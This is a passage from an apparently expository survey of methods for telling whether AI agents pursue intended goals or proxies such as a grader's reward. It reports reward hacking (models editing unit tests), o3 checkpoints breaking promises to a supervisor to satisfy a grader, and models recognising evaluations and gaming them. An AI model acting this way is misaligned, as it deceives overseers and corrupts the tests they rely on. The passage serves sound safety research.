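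The researcher also chooses which variables to look for. Mini and colleagues looked for channels that follow the cheese, and found some. If they had looked for channels that follow "the nearest yellow object", the same channels might have passed the same tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, what researchers can discover about a network depends on which interactions they try.

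Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the evidence they need, using Pearl's distinction between observing, intervening and asking what would have happened in a particular case. Applied to the maze agent, this gives:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the cheese's position | This layer contains information about the cheese | The agent uses that information |
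| Patches change the agent's route | Changing these activations changes the route in the mazes tested | These are the only activations that matter, or the effect will carry over to new kinds of maze |
| An edited activation steers the agent | The overseer can influence where the agent goes | The network normally represents its goal this way |

The second row concerns the difference between a sufficient and a necessary cause. The 11 channels are sufficient to redirect the agent in many mazes. To find out whether they are necessary, an overseer would have to disable them and check whether the agent can still find the cheese. The stronger effect of real cheese suggests that the agent often could.

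Joshi and colleagues are cautious about claims of what would have happened in a particular case. An overseer can easily check some of these claims in a trained network by rerunning it on the same input with one activation changed. Claims about the variable that the activation supposedly represents are harder to check. To say that the agent would have gone left if it had represented the coin as being on the left, the overseer has to know that the edit changed the coin's represented position and nothing else.

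A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as going further than the evidence supported. The study attributes this largely to loose terminology. For example, "the network encodes X" may mean only that a probe can read X, but many readers will take it to mean that the network uses X.

### From a used cue to a goal

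The maze experiments show that the agent uses the cheese's position. This alone establishes only that the cheese is a cue, not that it is a means or a goal. An agent whose only goal was to reach the corner might use the cheese to locate it, since the two were always close together in training. Its network would also contain channels that track the cheese, and patching them would change its route.

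The hand edits help with this question because they show where the agent goes in response. An agent that used the cheese to find the corner should head for a place near the marked square, or combine the mark with what it can see of the corner. Mini and colleagues' agent often headed for the marked square itself, even when that meant turning away from the corner. This is consistent with the agent pursuing the cheese's perceived location in those mazes. The agent might still want the cheese only as a means of finishing the episode, and editing the cheese's position cannot rule that out.

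If the edit sends the agent to an empty square and the episode continues, an overseer could learn more by watching what the agent does there. If it stays for as long as the edit lasts, the marked place seems to be its goal. If it soon leaves for the corner, the cheese may have been a step toward reaching the corner. The overseer could then restore the original activations and see whether the agent goes back for the real cheese.

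For agents with a critic, the overseer can also test whether a variable affects the critic's estimate of future reward. This needs a separate test because the CoinRun critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, while the actor ran straight through it. A patch that raises the critic's estimate shows what the critic has learned to associate with reward. Only a patch to the actor can show what the agent will do, because the critic doesn't choose the moves.

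## Language models: the task or the grader

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning want it to do the task a user sets, and a grader scores its answers. The grader may be a set of unit tests for code, a reward model or a second language model. The term also covers whatever scores the model in later tests or monitors it in use. When the grader scores answers correctly, the answer that does the task also earns a high score, so a model with a perfect training record might be pursuing either goal. A model is reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its designers intend.

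The grader's verdict is harder to train away as a proxy than the end of a CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in some training levels, so that agents that ran past it lost reward. Developers can't separate the grader's verdict from the reward in this way, because the verdict determines the reward. Like the evaluation simulator in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a reward-seeking model can score at least as well as one that pursues the task, even where the grader is wrong. It loses reward only when it mispredicts the verdict, and training on those cases may just teach it to predict better.

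Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, is different from reward seeking. A model can reward hack without representing a grader at all, for example by following a learned habit of skipping difficult tests. And a reward-seeking model may behave exactly as the designers intended, as long as it expects that to score well.

### What a model writes about its reasons

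Some language models mention graders in the reasoning they write before answering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

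That example is unusually clear. If a model writes that some answer will get a higher reward, the statement may just mean that the answer is good, or it may repeat a phrase from the many texts about AI systems that chase reward. The model may also be pursuing the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

The absence of such sentences is weak evidence too. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without the reasoning. Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled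 training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, steering the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The steering result is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention, but a model can be influenced by a representation of the grader without putting the grader before the task.

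The written reasoning may also come too late to explain the decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the small language model GPT-OSS-20B fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid written as text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text explicitly committed to a move, and in 99.87% of these the preference had settled earlier, typically by about 523 tokens (word fragments), so the stated decision usually reported a preference the model already had. The reasoning still affected the choice, because when the researchers transplanted reasoning from other decisions, the model's forced choices followed it.

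### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore measure whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They alter these beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as fact. Their first claims concern Python style. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, and both work equally well. The researchers also use two other neutral choices: single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop.

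One copy of the model learns from the documents that the grader rewards comprehensions while another party, such as users, prefers loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then solve the same programming tasks. With G for the grader, D for the other party, f for comprehensions and ¬f for loops, the grader gap is

rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

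Suppose, as an invented example, that a model uses comprehensions in 50% of its answers by default. The grader's preference moves that rate g percentage points in the direction the grader favours, and the other party's preference moves it d points the opposite way. The two copies then have rates of 50 + g − d and 50 − g + d, so the gap is 2(g − d). If g is 25 and d is 5, the rates are 70% and 30% and the gap is 40 points. If both are 20, the gap is zero, as it would be for a model that ignores both parties. The gap therefore measures how much more the grader's preference affects the model than the other party's does, not the grader's total effect.

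Højmark and colleagues often report the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 98% and a rise from 30% to 70% are both about 1.69.

They compared the grader with three other parties: the worldwide community of users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law on code clarity, which they expected to matter least. Each set of beliefs came from about 4,600 documents, with the amount of text matched for the two parties. The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they had described AI models writing comprehensions to please a grader, the model might have imitated that behavior.

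### Why one belief is not enough

Teaching the model only that the grader likes comprehensions, then checking whether it writes more of them, would be simpler but ambiguous. A model that cares only about users might also write more, because it infers that users probably like what the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a European law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and switched to comprehensions. Other models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the test couldn't show whom a model was trying to please.

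A shorter account by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that thousands of documents about comprehensions might make them more salient to the model, regardless of who the documents say likes them. The contrast deals with both problems. A model that has learned that users prefer loops can't infer that they share the grader's taste. Any general push towards comprehensions raises both rates in the formula, so it largely cancels out.

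The two copies correspond to the middle rows of the two-by-two design for CoinRun, where the coin and the end are on opposite sides. The rows where both parties agree are missing, so the method can't detect an effect that appears only when they agree.

### Checking the measure on models with known preferences

To test whether the gap identifies the right party, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gap favoured its own party over both of the others. For example, the version trained to favour the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

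On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users still slightly favoured the grader. Gpt-oss-120b had leaned towards the grader before this training, and the training moved it towards users on all four sets. Either the gap detected this change but indicated the wrong favourite on those three sets, or the training was too weak to change the favourite there. Højmark and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because their checks before the document training also showed that this version had learned its preference least well.

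A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood had rewarded them for passing unit tests by any method, and they had learned to edit the tests. The table gives their average grader gap over the three other parties, for comprehensions in short Python tasks.

| Model | Ordinary version | Version trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
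| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests would not lead a model to follow a grader's preferences about Python style, so the larger gaps suggest the model learned something broader. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. Kimi's smaller rise is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

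### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks. In some sets, the model faced an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a report, and had to act by writing code.

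Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap between the grader and each other party rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The estimated probability of a rise was 1.000 for all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in the short Python tasks, but in one set of ethical dilemmas the estimated probability that the grader gained on users was only 0.171.

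Every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The gap also grew among answers with reasoning of similar length. A harder problem is that later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while solving tasks, and in the four original sets of tasks these mentions were almost always about the grader. To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each comparison, but the filter discarded nearly all the early checkpoint's answers in ten of the sets.

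An answer could also pass the filter by mentioning only the grader. A model that remembers what the grader likes but never thinks of what the leadership likes isn't knowingly overriding its developers. Its behaviour still depends on its belief about the grader, so it is still reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. But part of the rise may reflect how readily that belief comes to mind during a coding task, not how the model resolves a conflict it has noticed.

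### Honesty and the grader

Because quotation marks matter little, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but could get permission to use it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

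| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the unit tests, and broke its promise. Here the model knowingly overrode what the leadership wanted, which the style experiments couldn't establish. However, Højmark and colleagues picked the transcript for its clarity and do not present it as typical.

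Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. The documents about a grader that rewards completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, whereas those about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. The model may already have assumed that completing the task was what counted. A developer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

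The documents described situations much like this test, so the copies may have learned how to respond to that kind of situation in particular. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training. Both tests used checkpoints from a single training run, not the o3 model that OpenAI released.

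### What the contrast leaves open

The documents, like an instrumental variable, should affect behaviour only through the beliefs they are meant to instil. Fine-tuning on millions of words could change a model in other ways. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models across a wide range of unrelated prompts, which might have revealed such changes. One party's documents might also be more believable than another's. A constant difference in believability would bias every gap, but it could not explain why the gap grows between checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism. The late ratings were slightly lower for all the parties, which gives no sign that the difference changed in the grader's favour.

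A null result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training method many times before the method worked reliably. On a new model, a gap near zero could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking, that it never recalled the documents during the task, or that it gives both parties equal weight. The comparison also covers only the parties the researchers chose. A model might put the grader above OpenAI's leadership but put something else above both, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

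The gap also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, since both would follow the grader. The second kind might want approval to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another possibility, a model whose final aim is to have influence once deployed, even if that sometimes means giving up reward. An overseer could try something like Kenton and colleagues' cut by teaching another pair of copies that the grader's scores no longer affect training or deployment. A model that wanted high scores only for their effects should then stop following the grader, while one that wanted them for their own sake should continue. This test would work only if the model believed that the scores had lost their effects.

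### A key with no door

A language model might also follow proxies other than the grader. Pretraining on text may have given it habits that nobody has connected with the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a small example, again with GPT-OSS-20B in a text grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, so the model no longer needed it.

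The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few mistaken moves, but 75% of them took it closer to the key. The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the model treated the key mainly as a means to an end, as Déletang and colleagues' better-trained agent did when the researchers opened the door. The remaining 17% shows that the model was still somewhat attracted to the key, even though the key was useless and the model could see the whole grid.

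In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, but it might have preferred that path anyway. When the study ran the same grids without the key, paired runs with and without it overlapped by only 65.6% on average. But two runs in an identical grid would also differ somewhat, because the model chooses its moves with some randomness. The share of keyless runs that took the same path would be a more direct comparison. The key did not help the model reach the goal, which it did slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%).

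The researchers conjecture that the model has learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the cause differs from that in Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, where keys were worth collecting because of the reward in that same game. The experiment doesn't test the conjecture. One way to test it would be to replace the key with an object that has the same function but no such associations, such as a numbered token, and see whether the attraction disappears.

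### Finding the cause by editing the prompt

Someone had to think of the useless key before anyone could test for it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that partly automates the work of finding what to test. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of which come from real conversations, and a second language model looks for surprising behaviour in the responses. An investigator agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

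When explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min), Google's model Gemma-3-27B said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, and Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and left the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the names were a cause of the error. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

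Karvonen and colleagues score other methods against the experiments' results, not the investigator's explanations. They count a proposed cause as real if the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is 15 points or less. The wide margin helps because, with 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. They also filter out edits that change several things at once, since these would not show which change mattered.

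They then gave another language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to three tools that read the target model's activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed. But one of the tools, which describes activations in words, explicitly identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect. Similarly, a probe can detect a feature in the activations without showing whether it causes the behaviour.

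In the odd-number example, an overseer could edit the prompt by deleting the stray block or changing it to reward odd numbers. If the model then returned odd numbers, the block had caused its disobedience. However, such edits change only the prompt. A model that learned during training what graders usually want will keep that belief under every version of the prompt, so Højmark and colleagues had to change the model itself.

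### Models that recognise a test

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the grader's and the other party's preferences in the prompt. This method could detect a preference: when they instructed a model to favour one party, the gap was in that party's favour. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoints also favoured the grader. But the gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank, which contradicts the result from the documents.

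They attribute the disagreement mainly to the models noticing that they were being tested. A prompt in which the grader's preference conflicts with the user's looks artificial, and the late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was being evaluated. In one run, a model decided to follow the user because that was what the real graders would reward. In another, a model thought the stated grader preference was a trap. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass a test for reward-seeking by working out what the testers hope to see.

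Their case for trusting the documents over the prompts is partly circular, since one of their reasons is that they expected reward-seeking to rise during training, which the experiment was meant to test. The gaps could also be smaller because the late checkpoint was generally less responsive to instructions in its prompt, which would shrink its response to any preference stated there. The transcripts in which models discuss the test are better evidence, but clear examples were rare.

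Test recognition is a problem for every behavioural method, because it adds a variable that the overseer may not be able to change. Suppose a model acts honestly in 95% of the situations that it takes for tests and in 50% of the others. Suppose too that it takes 90% of real tests for tests, but only 10% of ordinary use. An overseer would measure honesty as

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%,

while in ordinary use it would be

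0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%.

Running more tests would only make the first figure more precise. Everything the overseer sees in the laboratory happens during a test, much as the coin was at the end of the level in training. Deliberately varying the tests doesn't break that connection unless some of them are realistic enough to pass for ordinary use.

The overseer can instead try to change whether the model believes it is being tested. Steering the model's activations can do this, with the usual risk of changing more than the intended belief. Training it on documents can also do this, and the test prompt then contains no stated conflict for the model to notice.

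A model might still recognise the implanted belief as a test. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers from their fine-tuned models for signs of this. They found one, in which a model trained to reward-hack raised the possibility that the information about the grader was a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down, and the researchers are uncertain whether the method will keep working on more capable models.
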